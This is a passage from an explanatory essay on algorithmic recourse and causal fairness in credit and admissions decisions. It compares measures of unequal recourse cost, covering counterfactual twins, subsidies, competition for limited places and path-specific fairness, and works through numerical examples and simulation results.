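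She might also pass without taking the advice. Plečko and colleagues mention this possibility but don't quantify it. Their equation gives a chance of 29 per cent, so going to office hours improves her chances by 21 percentage points. Someone who looked only at students who attended and passed would overestimate the advice's effect.

The bank's fair rule behaves similarly. Suppose, for illustration, that U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 in both groups. The table gives the applicant's chance of approval next time if the bank recomputes U from her new income. The correlation measures how closely her new U follows her old one.

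| Correlation between old and new U | She does nothing | She adds 5 to her income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing redrawn) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 0 (everything redrawn) | 50% | 69% |

Her twin has the same chances, because neither U nor how it is redrawn depends on A. But the advice to earn 5 more is now much less likely to work than it seemed. With a correlation of 0.5, she would have to earn about 13.6 more to have a 90 per cent chance of approval. Plečko and colleagues allow for this by defining recourse as the action that takes the least effort while reaching a chosen probability of success, so the effort she needs depends on how sure she wants to be.

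Redrawing U does not in itself give her recourse. Suppose the bank knew about her raise and removed it from its estimate, so that it used her true U at the time of the second application. Her chances would then be those in the middle column whether or not she had earned more. With a correlation of 0.5, she would have a 39 per cent chance of approval when she reapplied, and nothing she did could raise it. A bank could cite such approvals as evidence that its rejections are reversible, even though the approvals were due only to luck.

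Redrawing can remove the error in the software-engineering example, though. If autonomy were drawn afresh after people got their degrees, a past rejection would reveal nothing about a person's current autonomy. König and colleagues suggest a case where redrawing is realistic. A psychiatric hospital decides each day whether a patient may go out, based partly on a quick examination, and both the weather and the questions asked vary from day to day. Redrawing is far less plausible for autonomy, or for most of what a lender would want to know about someone's character.

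### How much is redrawn?

To advise the student, her teachers need to know how much of her first result will carry over. Plečko and colleagues start from a condition they call post-recourse stability. Background variables of features that the action does not affect must stay the same. For features downstream of the action, the personal part must stay the same, and the circumstantial part must be redrawn from the same distribution as before.

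The condition fails if people do better on a test because they have taken it before. It also fails if students are more stressed and have slept less when they take the second exam. In one version of the example, average stress rises by one standard deviation and average sleep falls by one standard deviation, which lowers the student's chance of passing after attending office hours from 50 to about 14 per cent. If only one protected group faced that extra strain, the same effort would be worth much less to its members.

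When the condition holds, records from before anyone acted are enough to show how scores are distributed among students who attend office hours, but not whether a student who did badly the first time will do badly again. To model this, Plečko and colleagues use ranks. A person's rank on a feature is the share of people with the same direct causes whose value is no higher than theirs. They link the rank before the action to the rank after it with Frank's copula. A copula is a function that describes how two ranks vary together, and Frank's has a single parameter, τ. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at τ = 0 the new rank is unrelated to the old one.

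The calculation takes each feature downstream of the action in causal order. It finds the person's current rank on that feature, draws many possible new ranks from the copula and converts each into a feature value, given the new values of the feature's causes. The estimated chance of success is the share of these simulated versions of the person that the classifier approves. Records from a single point in time can't determine τ, so Plečko and colleagues suggest trying several values and seeing how much the estimate changes.

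An experiment tested this on the home-equity credit records of 10,459 applicants, using a random forest and its ten most important features. It selected rejected applicants who had paid on time on fewer than 70 per cent of their accounts and whose card balances exceeded 50 per cent of their limits. The simulated action raised the share of accounts paid on time to 85 per cent and cut balances to 20 per cent of limits. The experiment then drew 100 possible outcomes for each person at τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. As τ fell further below 1, the outcomes spread more widely and the applicant's estimated chance of approval changed. A lender that assumes τ = 1 would overstate how certain an applicant's outcome is.

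A lender that records the same people before and after they act can estimate τ and test whether the copula fits. The credit data contained no such pairs, so Plečko and colleagues simulated them from a simplified model of the data. In one version, ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3. In the other, each person's new rank was drawn at random between their old rank and the top, so nobody got worse and stability failed. They ran the test 100 times on each version, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs each time. The test behaved as it should on the first version, where the copula was right, and usually detected the failure on the second, with very low p-values.

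When stability fails, they drop the copula and predict each new feature value from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. For linear models they prove that, with enough data, using a person's earlier record reduces the squared prediction error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the background variables before and after. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the error by a quarter. They tested this method on the simulated data in which everyone's rank rose, with 10,000 initial records and 50 test applicants. Its predictions came closest to the true distribution of outcomes, followed by those of a regression that ignored people's earlier values, and the copula did worst.

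These experiments show that the methods can recover patterns that the researchers put into the data. They do not measure how much of a real borrower's situation is redrawn between applications, and they do not compare protected groups. Real before-and-after records would be harder to interpret because people choose whether to follow advice. The methods can account for this choice if it depends only on recorded features. But if the people who follow the advice were already improving for unrecorded reasons, the advice will seem to work better than it does. Plečko and colleagues leave that case to future work.

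### Jobs, courses and debts

A new job with an advertised salary is close to a hard intervention. A bank that recomputes U will reward it, so counterfactual fairness does not rule out advice here, but the bank will require a salary of 40 from one group and 50 from the other. Karimi and colleagues point out that moving to better-paid work also changes a person's length of employment, and a lender may count a short one against her. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that law or discouragement may keep members of a protected group out of an occupation, in which case a person and her twin do not have the same feasible actions. Overtime at a wage that is the same for both groups is closer to a shift, and in that case the recomputed rule gives usable advice and remains fair.

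Taking a course is harder to model. In the bank's model, training is part of U, so a course would have to change U itself, and some researchers model effort as a change in U over time. The bank could instead record years of further study, E, and use the equation X = 40 + 10A + 2E + U. After three years of study, the applicant's income rises from 35 to 41. If the bank subtracts only the 10A, it approves her. If it also subtracts the 40 and the 2E, it gets 41 − 40 − 0 − 6 = −5 and rejects her. Both rules are counterfactually fair if A has no influence on E. A bank that subtracts more than fairness requires can therefore take away her recourse without making its decisions fairer.

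Paying off part of a debt is a shift, but clearing it completely is a hard intervention, because everyone ends at zero. Suppose people with A = 0 typically owe 20 and people with A = 1 typically owe 12, and the bank approves anyone who owes at least 15 less than is typical for their group. A person with A = 0 who clears her debt is 20 below her group's typical debt and gets the loan. A person with A = 1 who clears hers is only 12 below, so the bank rejects her even though she has no debt left to pay off.

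## When advice exists, does it cost every group the same?

Suppose the bank rejects both an applicant and her counterfactual twin, and each of them can do something to get approved. Counterfactual fairness doesn't limit how much harder one has to work than the other. Under the bank's fair rule, she earns 35, her twin earns 45, and each has to earn 5 more, so the costs happen to match when measured in money. They differ when measured as a percentage of income, because she needs a raise of 14 per cent and her twin needs one of 11 per cent. Calling recourse fair or unfair therefore requires choosing how to measure cost and which people to compare.

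### Three measures of unequal recourse

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) proposed the earliest measure in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*. They define a rejected person's cost as the distance from that person's features to the nearest point the classifier approves. They then average this cost over each group's rejected members and take the difference between the averages. To show why the difference matters, they imagine a lender that tells one applicant to double their net worth and an applicant from another group to take an inexpensive course in money management. Both technically have recourse, but the first has only what they call "token recourse".

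Distance leaves out how one feature affects another, so von Kügelgen and colleagues replace it with the causal cost of recourse, which includes downstream effects. In the example by Karimi and colleagues, the applicant could get a loan with a raise of $10,000, because 30 per cent of it would go into savings. Another applicant with the same salary and savings might support relatives and save only 10 per cent of a raise. This applicant is the same distance from approval but needs a raise of about $16,700. If one group has more relatives to support, only the gap in average causal cost will reflect this difference.

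Von Kügelgen and colleagues also compare each person with their counterfactual twin. Write r for the causal cost of recourse, which is zero for anyone the classifier already approves. With two groups, the three measures are

distance gap = |average distance among the rejected with A = 0 − average distance among the rejected with A = 1|

causal gap = |average r among the rejected with A = 0 − average r among the rejected with A = 1|

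individual gap = the largest value of |r(person) − r(twin)| in the data

Recourse is group-fair if the causal gap is zero and individually fair if the individual gap is zero. The individual gap is a maximum, so one badly treated person is enough to make it large, and it tends to grow as an auditor examines more people. None of the three measures depends on which group is worse off. Cavus and Yardimci use a directional version that counts a gap only when the historically unprivileged group has the higher cost.

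### Equal averages can hide opposite treatment

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the two group measures can both be zero while every rejected person has a twin who needs to do nothing at all. In their example, U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and

X = U if A = 1, and X = 1 − U if A = 0

The classifier approves people with X = 1. For example, suppose U = 1 means that a worker is outspoken and X = 1 means that the worker has a good appraisal. Managers give good appraisals to outspoken men (A = 1) and quiet women (A = 0), and poor appraisals to everyone else.

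| Worker | U | Appraisal X | Decision | Distance to the cut-off at 0.5 | Twin's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outspoken man | 1 | 1 | approves | 0 | 0.5 |
| Quiet man | 0 | 0 | rejects | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outspoken woman | 1 | 0 | rejects | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quiet woman | 0 | 1 | approves | 0 | 0.5 |

The classifier rejects half of each group, and everyone it rejects is 0.5 from the cut-off, so the average distance is the same for both groups. But each rejected worker would have got a good appraisal, and needed no recourse, if they had been of the other sex.

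This classifier is not counterfactually fair, and the individual gap here mostly reflects that. In *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022) object that this measure always shows maximal unfairness when the twin has already been approved. They instead compare each person with similar people from both groups, and divide the average cost in one set by the average cost in the other. But an auditor using this ratio would miss the unfairness in the appraisal example, where a rejected woman and a rejected man have identical records and identical costs, so the ratio would be 1.

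Raimondi and colleagues also report how many people in each group have any recourse. Average cost can only be calculated for people who have recourse, so it can fall when the worst-placed people have none and are left out. Kothari and colleagues found many fixed predictions in ordinary credit models, so any audit of average costs should also report the share of each group that has recourse.

The average cost among rejected people also doesn't show how many people were rejected. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, give the example of a classifier that rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another of the same size. If the average cost is the same in both groups, the result is fair by the usual measures, even though ten times as many people in the second group face that cost. They multiply the average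 by the group's rejection rate to get an expected cost for the whole group. Their other measure, social burden, counts only qualified people whom the classifier rejects.

Individually fair recourse is the more demanding standard, and in a large population it usually implies group fairness. If U has the same distribution in both groups and every person's cost equals their twin's, then the rejected people in one group are the twins of those in the other, and the two groups have the same average cost. In small samples, the averages may differ. In one simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, with 50 rejected people from each group, a classifier with an individual gap of zero still had a causal gap of 0.90.

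### A fair decision with unequal costs

The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues that a counterfactually fair classifier can also produce unequal costs, on all three measures, needs only one feature. X is income relative to the average, and

X = (2 − A)U

where U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier approves anyone with above-average income, that is, X > 0. Since 2 − A is either 2 or 1, income always has the same sign as U, and twins get the same decision.

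A person with U = −1 has an income of −2 if A = 0 and −1 if A = 1. The person and their twin are both rejected, but the one with A = 0 must raise their income by 2 and the other by 1. In every rejected pair, the one with A = 0 needs twice the increase. The difference between the two increases is the size of U, so it has no upper limit. Among people with a negative U, the average size of U is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the average increase needed is about 1.60 in the group with A = 0 and 0.80 in the group with A = 1.

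By most other standards, this classifier does very well. It approves half of each group, and it never makes a mistake, because the example defines creditworthy people as those with above-average income. Its social burden is zero in both groups, since it rejects no qualified person. The unfairness appears only in what rejected people have to do to be approved, which depends on how far they are from the cut-off. Counterfactual fairness does not capture this because it depends only on which side of the cut-off a person is on.

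How unequal the burden is depends on how hard it is for each person to earn an extra unit of income. In money, the ratio is 2 to 1. In percentiles of the whole population, the measure that Ustun and colleagues use, the person with A = 0 has to climb 41 and the twin 27, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. In percentiles of their own group, both have to climb from the 16th to the 50th, so the gap disappears. This last measure would be right if pay in the A = 0 group moves around more, so that the same effort earns twice as much, but wrong if people in that group start further behind and find each extra pound as hard to earn as anyone else does. The record of incomes is the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to find out how people's incomes change.

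### Would a different classifier equalise the costs?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that perfectly fair recourse in this example would require a constant classifier, one that approves everybody or nobody. This is right for twins. Suppose the bank set a separate cut-off for each group so that the costs matched for twins with U = −1. At U = −0.9, the twin with A = 0 is 0.2 closer to their group's cut-off than at U = −1, but the other twin is only 0.1 closer to theirs, so the costs differ.

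The groups' average distances below the cut-off are easier to equalise, but doing so requires a separate cut-off for each group. With a single cut-off, the group with the wider spread of incomes is always further below it on average. The table gives three pairs of cut-offs that equalise the averages, calculated from the example's equation, and shows how each pair affects twins with U = −1.

| Cut-off for A = 0 / A = 1 | Approved, A = 0 / A = 1 | Average distance, A = 0 / A = 1 | Distance for twins with U = −1, A = 0 / A = 1 |
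|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (original) | 50% / 50% | 1.60 / 0.80 | 2 / 1 |
| −3.57 / 0 | 96% / 50% | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0 / 1 |
| 0 / 1.44 | 50% / 7% | 1.60 / 1.60 | 2 / 2.44 |
| −1.54 / 0.77 | 78% / 22% | 1.15 / 1.15 | 0.46 / 1.77 |

If the bank lowers the cut-off for the first group only, it has to approve nearly everyone in that group. If it keeps the total number of approvals the same, as in the last row, it approves 78 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other, and 28 per cent of its decisions are wrong. All three pairs violate counterfactual fairness. In the last row, 56 per cent of people would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. For the twins with U = −1, the cost gap is reversed and larger than it was originally.

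Gupta and colleagues anticipate the complaint that equalising recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged", and reply that it assumes the bar was in the right place. That reply is good when past discrimination has distorted the cut-off or the data behind it, but much weaker here, because the original cut-off perfectly separates good borrowers from bad ones. Researchers have trained classifiers to reduce gaps in recourse in less extreme cases, but here the gap comes from a difference in incomes, which changing the classifier doesn't remove.

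### Changing incomes instead

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest leaving the classifier alone and changing the conditions that produce the gap, through what they call societal interventions. Their example is a subsidy with three settings:

- p, the share of people with A = 0 who are selected at random to be eligible;
- t, a threshold, so that only eligible people with U below t are paid;
- s, the amount each of them receives.

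For someone who receives the subsidy, income becomes 2U + s. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require t to be at most 0 and s to be at most −2t, so the subsidy never moves anyone over the cut-off. Every decision therefore stays the same, and the classifier remains counterfactually fair, but rejected people who receive the subsidy are now closer to the cut-off.

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' main case, p = 1, t = −0.75 and s = 1.5, so everyone in the group whose income is below −1.5, about 45 per cent of its rejected members, receives 1.5. The average cost in the group falls from 1.60 to 0.92. They write that the subsidy makes the required effort the same in both groups, but by their own equations a gap of 0.12 remains. No subsidy of this form can narrow it further.

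They judge each subsidy by comparing its benefit, the reduction in the gap between the groups' average costs, with the total money paid out. In this model the comparison can't favour one subsidy over another. No payment takes anyone past the cut-off, so each unit of money removes exactly one unit of distance, and benefit is always proportional to spending. For example, paying 0.5 to everyone with U below −0.25 reaches 80 per cent of the group's rejected members, while paying 3 to everyone with U below −1.5 reaches 13 per cent, but both schemes cost the same and cut the gap by 0.40. The group average can't show whether it is better to help many people a little or a few people a lot.

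A flat payment can also leave someone closer to the cut-off than a person who was slightly better off. In the main case, someone with U = −0.74 receives nothing and has 1.48 to go, while someone with U = −0.76 receives 1.5 and has 0.02 to go. Paying each rejected person half of their original shortfall would avoid this. It would also close all three gaps, because everyone with A = 0 would be exactly as far from the cut-off as their twin. The average cost per rejected person would be 0.80 instead of 0.68. This would work only if people kept the full payment as they earned more. If the payment shrank to half of the remaining shortfall, a person at −2 would still have to earn the whole 2 herself.

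### Who should pay?

If nothing changes, applicants bear the cost. Constraining the classifier shifts it to the lender, which may have to offer credit to people it would otherwise turn down, and a subsidy shifts it to whoever funds the subsidy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe these options without choosing one. They suggest using the individual gap to decide whom to help, since it identifies the people whose costs differ most from their twins'. They also doubt that everyone in a disadvantaged group should get help to obtain credit, because some may be unable to pay their bills on time.

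It makes sense to ask first who caused the burden. In the income example, the bank predicts perfectly and did not create the difference in incomes, which favours a public remedy. When a classifier wrongly rejects qualified people, the burden comes from its own errors, and Barrainkua and colleagues find it troubling that applicants should have to correct them.

Lenders may also have their own reasons to shift costs onto applicants. Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, model a lender that can accept an applicant, reject them, or require them to meet a condition first. In the model, meeting the condition makes the applicant a better customer, and good borrowers are at least as likely as bad ones to meet it.

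Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good borrower earns the lender 10 and a bad one loses it 20. Without recourse, the lender accepts anyone at least 67 per cent likely to be good. Now suppose it can ask applicants to reduce their debts first, which adds 2 to the value of any borrower who does so, and that 80 per cent of good borrowers and 40 per cent of bad ones manage it. The lender's most profitable policy is to reject applicants below 43 per cent, set the requirement for those between 43 and 97 per cent, and accept those above 97 per cent outright. Applicants between 43 and 67 per cent gain a chance at a loan, while those between 67 and 97 per cent, who would have been accepted immediately, must now reduce their debts first.

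The model has no protected groups, but its results could matter for them. If one group's scores cluster just above the old cut-off, that group would bear most of the new burden. None of the three measures would record this properly, because they count people only as accepted or rejected and have no category for someone the lender used to accept but now turns away with a list of tasks to complete.

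Olckers and Walsh give a real example of such a programme, Path to Apple Card, which Apple offers to some of the people it turns down for its credit card. The others get only a refusal. One applicant in the programme had four months to pay off a closed card and cut credit-card debt from over $4,000 to under $670. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had completed the programme and been approved.

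### Effort and starting points

The measures so far treat equal cost as the goal, with little attention to why equal cost would be just. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) start from that question in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. Substantive equality of opportunity is the view that fair competition requires equal chances to prepare as well as the same rules for everyone. They adopt a version called luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose, but that differences in effort may count.

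They illustrate it with two students, Anne and Dawn, who are both turned down for a gifted programme. Anne scored just below the cut-off, and Dawn, who comes from a poorer background, scored far below it. Both then improve their scores a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, while Dawn is turned down three more times despite improving each time. The same rule applied to both, and Dawn may well have done more work.

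Following the economist John Roemer, Bell and colleagues sort people into types by their unchosen circumstances and compare each person only with others of the same type. Someone who has done well for their type has shown effort, whatever their absolute score. This is the reasoning behind measuring cost in percentiles of a person's own group, which made the gap disappear in the income example. It also leads to a selection rule in which each group gets places in proportion to its size, and those places go to the group's highest scorers.

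In the bank's original model, using this rule to approve the better-paid half of each group gives cut-offs of 40 for people with A = 0 and 50 for people with A = 1, the same as the bank's counterfactually fair rule. The two rules agree because income rises with U in both groups and U has the same distribution in each. They can disagree if the distribution of U differs between the groups.

Bell and colleagues tested the rule in a 20-round simulation that began with 1,000 applicants. Each round had 100 places and added 100 new applicants. People who succeeded left, and the rest tried to improve and apply again. The researchers varied how far behind the disadvantaged group's weaker members started, in standard deviations, and how much each group improved between rounds. They measured effort-to-recourse, the total change made by people who eventually succeeded after a rejection, and time-to-recourse,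 the number of rounds it took them. For runs without any correction, the table gives the disadvantaged group's effort as a multiple of the advantaged group's, and the extra rounds it needed.

| Starting gap | Effort ratio, equal effort | Extra rounds, equal effort | Effort ratio, disadvantaged group tries twice as hard | Extra rounds, disadvantaged group tries twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
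| 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.06 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 1.25 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.43 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.61 | −0.17 |

All of this happened even though the simulated selection satisfied demographic parity. With a starting gap of 3, people in the disadvantaged group had to try twice as hard to succeed about as quickly as everyone else.

Choosing within groups almost eliminated the difference in waiting time. It also reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 when both groups tried equally hard, but when the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.67. Bell and colleagues describe the rule as an improvement even in this case, but their figures support that only for waiting time. Roemer's principle doesn't aim for an equal effort ratio. A rule that compares people with their own group rewards those who are ahead of it, so if the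 whole group works harder, its successful members will still have done more work than successful members of the other group.

The simulation equates effort with improvement in a person's score, so it can't represent someone who works hard and improves little. That is a serious omission for a theory about rewarding effort. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that rewarding effort sometimes means choosing people with lower scores, and they leave the size of that loss for later work. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) develop the same approach in *How Much Effort Is Enough?* under the name "effort-aware fairness".

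### When many people want the same places

Dawn's difficulty was partly that other students were improving too. Most research on recourse assumes that the cut-off stays fixed while people act on their advice. But a bank with money for only k loans has no fixed cut-off. In *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), the cut-off is the k-th highest score, and each rejected applicant is told the easiest way to reach it.

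Suppose a bank can make two loans and five applicants earn 60, 50, 45, 40 and 35. The cut-off is 50, so the bank tells the last three to earn 50, and all three do. The applicant earning 60 gets one loan, and the four now earning 50 compete for the other. Each piece of advice was correct on its own, but it can't work for all three people who followed it. If the bank draws lots, the person who had to earn 15 more has the same one in four chance as the person who had to earn 5 more, and the applicant who would originally have got the second loan will probably lose it.

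Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, used four real datasets and two artificial ones to test what happens when all rejected people who are able to reach the original cut-off do so. They bore a real cost but, as a group, were hardly more likely to succeed than if nobody had acted. The approval rate also limits how many can succeed. If a lender approves 40 per cent of applicants, at most two-thirds of those it first rejected can succeed later, and only if they displace everyone it first approved.

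Jabbari's remedy sets higher targets to allow for the competition and advises some people not to try. This avoids wasted effort, but someone has to decide who receives which advice. On the Adult income data, the method recommended action to about 84 per cent of the rejected men who could have reached the original cut-off and 67 per cent of the rejected women who could have done so. Men's chances of success rose by 23 percentage points and women's by 11. The average cost per rejected person was lower for women, at 0.16 against 0.28, largely because more of them were not advised to act. An auditor who looked only at average cost could conclude that the system favoured women.

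The value of advice also depends on how many others follow it. On the German credit data, when half of the people with a recommendation acted on it, total costs halved, but the success rate fell by only a third, from 31 to 21 per cent, because those who acted faced less competition.

Applicants can often go to more than one lender, which gives some room for improvement. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) treat recourse as a matching problem between people and lenders with limited places. Suppose two people need recourse, and lenders P and Q have one place each. At P, recourse has a cost of 1 for either person. At Q, it has a cost of 2 for the first person and 5 for the second. A planner would send the first person to Q and the second to P, for a total cost of 3 instead of 6. Khotanlou and colleagues define the welfare gap as the shortfall from everyone getting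 their best option. Moving places between lenders can shrink the gap but can't close it while there are fewer places than people.

The most efficient assignment can make unequal recourse worse. It maximises total benefit, where each person's benefit falls as their cost rises. If the lender has one place for the twins with U = −1, who face costs of 2 and 1, it goes to the twin with A = 1, who has the lower cost. A group that faces higher costs would therefore also miss out when places are limited.

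Khotanlou and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to the people who benefit least, at some loss of total benefit. This helps when a planner can make one person slightly worse off to make another much better off. No such trade is possible with a single place, and any formula that only adds up people's benefits, however it weights large and small ones, still gives the place to the twin with the easier recourse. To give the other twin a chance, the lender would have to reserve places by group, as Bell and colleagues propose, or draw lots.

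## Can one classifier satisfy both demands, and what does it give up?

One classifier can satisfy both demands if applicants can change at least one input that the protected attribute A does not influence. The simplest such classifier loses a lot of accuracy. Most alternatives either are designed to recover that accuracy or satisfy only a weaker kind of fairness.

### Using only what A does not influence

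Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair, meaning that it costs a person and their counterfactual twin the same, under three conditions (their Proposition 3.6):

1. the classifier uses only non-descendants of A;
2. the person and the twin have the same feasible actions;
3. each action costs both of them the same.

The proof shows that the two people face the same minimisation problem. They choose from the same actions at the same costs, and any action that works for one also works for the other, because the classifier receives the same inputs for both after the same action. A does not influence those inputs before anyone acts, and an action cannot create such an influence, since it only replaces equations with fixed values and so removes arrows from the causal graph. The lowest-cost action that works is therefore the same for both people.

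The condition on costs is easier to meet than it looks. A person and their twin start from the same value on every feature that can help them, so their costs differ only if the same change is harder for one group. Income isn't one of those features. Someone who earns 35 needs more effort to reach 50 than a twin who earns 45, but income is a descendant of A, so this classifier can't use it or anything downstream of it, and raising it would help neither of them.

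Suppose a lender approves sole traders who hold a bookkeeping certificate, and sex has had no influence on who holds one. The course costs 300 and is in the evening, so a rejected woman also has to pay 200 for childcare, which her twin would not need. The lender treats the two alike, but recourse costs her 500 and her twin 300. If a new law barred women from the course, only her twin would have recourse.

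An audit of the classifier's inputs would not reveal either problem. A long-standing barrier would usually be easier to spot, because fewer women would hold the certificate. The certificate would then be a causal descendant of sex, so the lender could not use it. The guarantee is most at risk from new barriers and from those that affect people only when they try to change something after a rejection.

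### What the restriction costs in accuracy

Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured the loss in simulations. They trained each classifier on 500 simulated people with three features, tested its accuracy on 3,000 others and calculated the cost of recourse for 50 rejected people from each group. The table gives their results for logistic regression on the linear model described earlier, in which X₂ is the only feature that is not a descendant of A.

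| Inputs | Accuracy | Causal gap between groups | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features and A | 89.5% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| All three features | 89.5% | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| X₂ only | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0 |
| X₂ and the true background variables of X₁ and X₃ | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0 |

Removing A and keeping its descendants made almost no difference. Also removing the descendants closed the individual gap but lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, in a task where guessing would be right about half the time. The other five simulated datasets gave similar results. Logistic regression was right 87 to 91 per cent of the time with all the inputs and 58 to 66 per cent of the time with only the non-descendants.

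The classifier in the last row of the table recovers the lost accuracy by using the background variables U₁ and U₃ in place of X₁ and X₃. Background variables are not descendants of A, so the guarantee still holds. U₁ and U₃ contain whatever is useful in X₁ and X₃ apart from the influence of A and the other features. Accuracy returned to 89.5 per cent and the individual gap stayed at zero, but rejected people could still act only on X₂.

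No lender could count on this result, because the researchers gave the classifier the true background variables. A lender has to infer them from people's records, using equations it can't fully check. If the equations are wrong, the inferred values may still partly depend on A, and the guarantee no longer holds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore describe the accuracy as an upper bound.

Even as an upper bound, an accuracy of 89.5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the paper's equations. In those equations, A raises or lowers by 1.25 the score that determines whether someone merits approval. A classifier that uses only X₂, U₁ and U₃ can't take this into account, so its best possible accuracy works out at about 80 per cent. The causal gap of 0.77 is also surprising. Such a classifier would give both groups the same distribution of costs, and with 50 people from each group, chance would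 seldom produce a gap above 0.4.

The researchers may have included A's own background variable among the classifier's inputs, which would explain both figures. In the simulation, this variable completely determines A, so including it would be equivalent to giving the classifier everyone's group. The individual gap would still be zero, because the variable is not a descendant of A and stays the same for the twin. Whether or not they did this, a lender that uses this method should leave the variable out, because a classifier that includes it can satisfy the formal definition of counterfactual fairness no matter how differently it treats the groups.

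### Penalising unequal recourse during training

Gupta and colleagues keep all the features and change how the classifier learns. They start from a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. For a linear boundary with weights w, their version solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + λE + ν × (training errors) subject to −E ≤ u ≤ E

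where u is the difference between the two groups' average distances to the boundary, counting only rejected people. The number ν sets how heavily errors count, and λ sets how heavily unequal recourse counts. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary SVM. As λ increases, a straight boundary tilts towards the group whose rejected members are further away, and a curved one can bend towards both groups.

Nobody knows whom the classifier will reject until it has been trained. Gupta and colleagues therefore train an ordinary SVM, note whom it rejects, and retrain with the penalty calculated for those people. They repeat this until the decisions stabilize.

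Another version works for classifiers whose formula is unavailable. It estimates each person's distance to the boundary with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated classifier near one person with a linear one. It then retrains the classifier with less weight on rejected people who are far from the boundary. Someone three times as far away as the nearest rejected person gets a third of that person's weight. Accepting these distant people adds less to the training error, so the boundary moves towards them.

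On four real datasets, the SVM method reduced the average gap by 51 to 100 per cent on the training data, but by only 0 to 55 per cent on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than about 1 per cent.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues included this method in their simulations under the name FairSVM. On the linear model, it reduced the distance gap from 1.18 with an ordinary SVM to 0.26, the causal gap from 0.44 to 0.12, and the individual gap from 2.11 to 0.78, but accuracy fell from 89.5 to 66.8 per cent. An SVM restricted to X₂ was slightly more accurate than FairSVM and had no individual gap. When the labels followed a nonlinear rule and the SVMs could use curved boundaries, FairSVM was 90.7 per cent accurate, but its individual gap was 1.16, higher than the ordinary SVM's 1.06.

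This is not surprising, since the penalty depends only on group averages, which can hide differences between twins. The method also does not ensure that decisions are counterfactually fair, so a lender that wanted to meet both standards would have to add a constraint on the decisions themselves.

Penalizing the causal cost of recourse would be closer to what matters, but that cost is much harder to compute. The distance to a linear boundary has a simple formula, whereas the causal cost requires searching over which features to change and by how much. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tried 15 values for each feature in every combination, which gives 4,095 possible actions per rejected person with three features and would give about 1.1 trillion with ten. The training algorithm would have to repeat this search each time it adjusted the classifier.

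Most training algorithms must also calculate how a small change in the classifier's weights would affect the penalty. This is awkward when such a change can switch the lowest-cost action from, say, paying off a debt to finding a new job. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can turn causal cost into a workable training constraint.

### Allowing A some influence

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of A on a decision as unfair, which can be hard to defend. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mainly in one sex, for which a diagnosis should take sex into account.

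The best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In 1973, as Loftus and colleagues recount, the university admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Sex influenced admission through the choice of department.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature a resolving variable if A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads to it from A without passing through a resolving variable. If there are no resolving variables, every path from A to the decision counts as unresolved discrimination.

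Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the same idea to individuals. They require that a person receive the decision they would have received if their protected attribute had been different only along the unfair paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that this is ordinary counterfactual fairness if every path counts as unfair.

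Suppose the bank treats income as a legitimate path. Its blind rule, which approves anyone who earns at least 40, now passes because A affects the decision only through income. The rejected applicant, who earns 35, can get the loan by earning 5 more. The bank no longer has to know how much group membership adds to income. It also no longer treats people with the same salary differently, so everyone who takes a job that pays 45 gets approved.

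But she and her twin again need different increases in income. Her twin earns 45 and needs none. If U = −15, the twins earn 25 and 35 and the bank rejects both, but the first needs 15 more and the second only 5.

The bank could also permit part of A's influence. Say that 6 of the 10 in extra income that comes with A = 1 reflects work in better-paid occupations, which the bank accepts, and the other 4 reflects higher pay for the same work, which it considers unfair. Chiappa and Gillam's method infers each person's background variables, then recomputes their features with A set to a baseline value on the unfair paths alone. With A = 0 as the baseline, this means subtracting 4 from the income of everyone with A = 1. The table shows the result for the twins who earn 25 and 35.

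| Influence the bank permits | Rule | Extra income needed, A = 0 | Extra income needed, A = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
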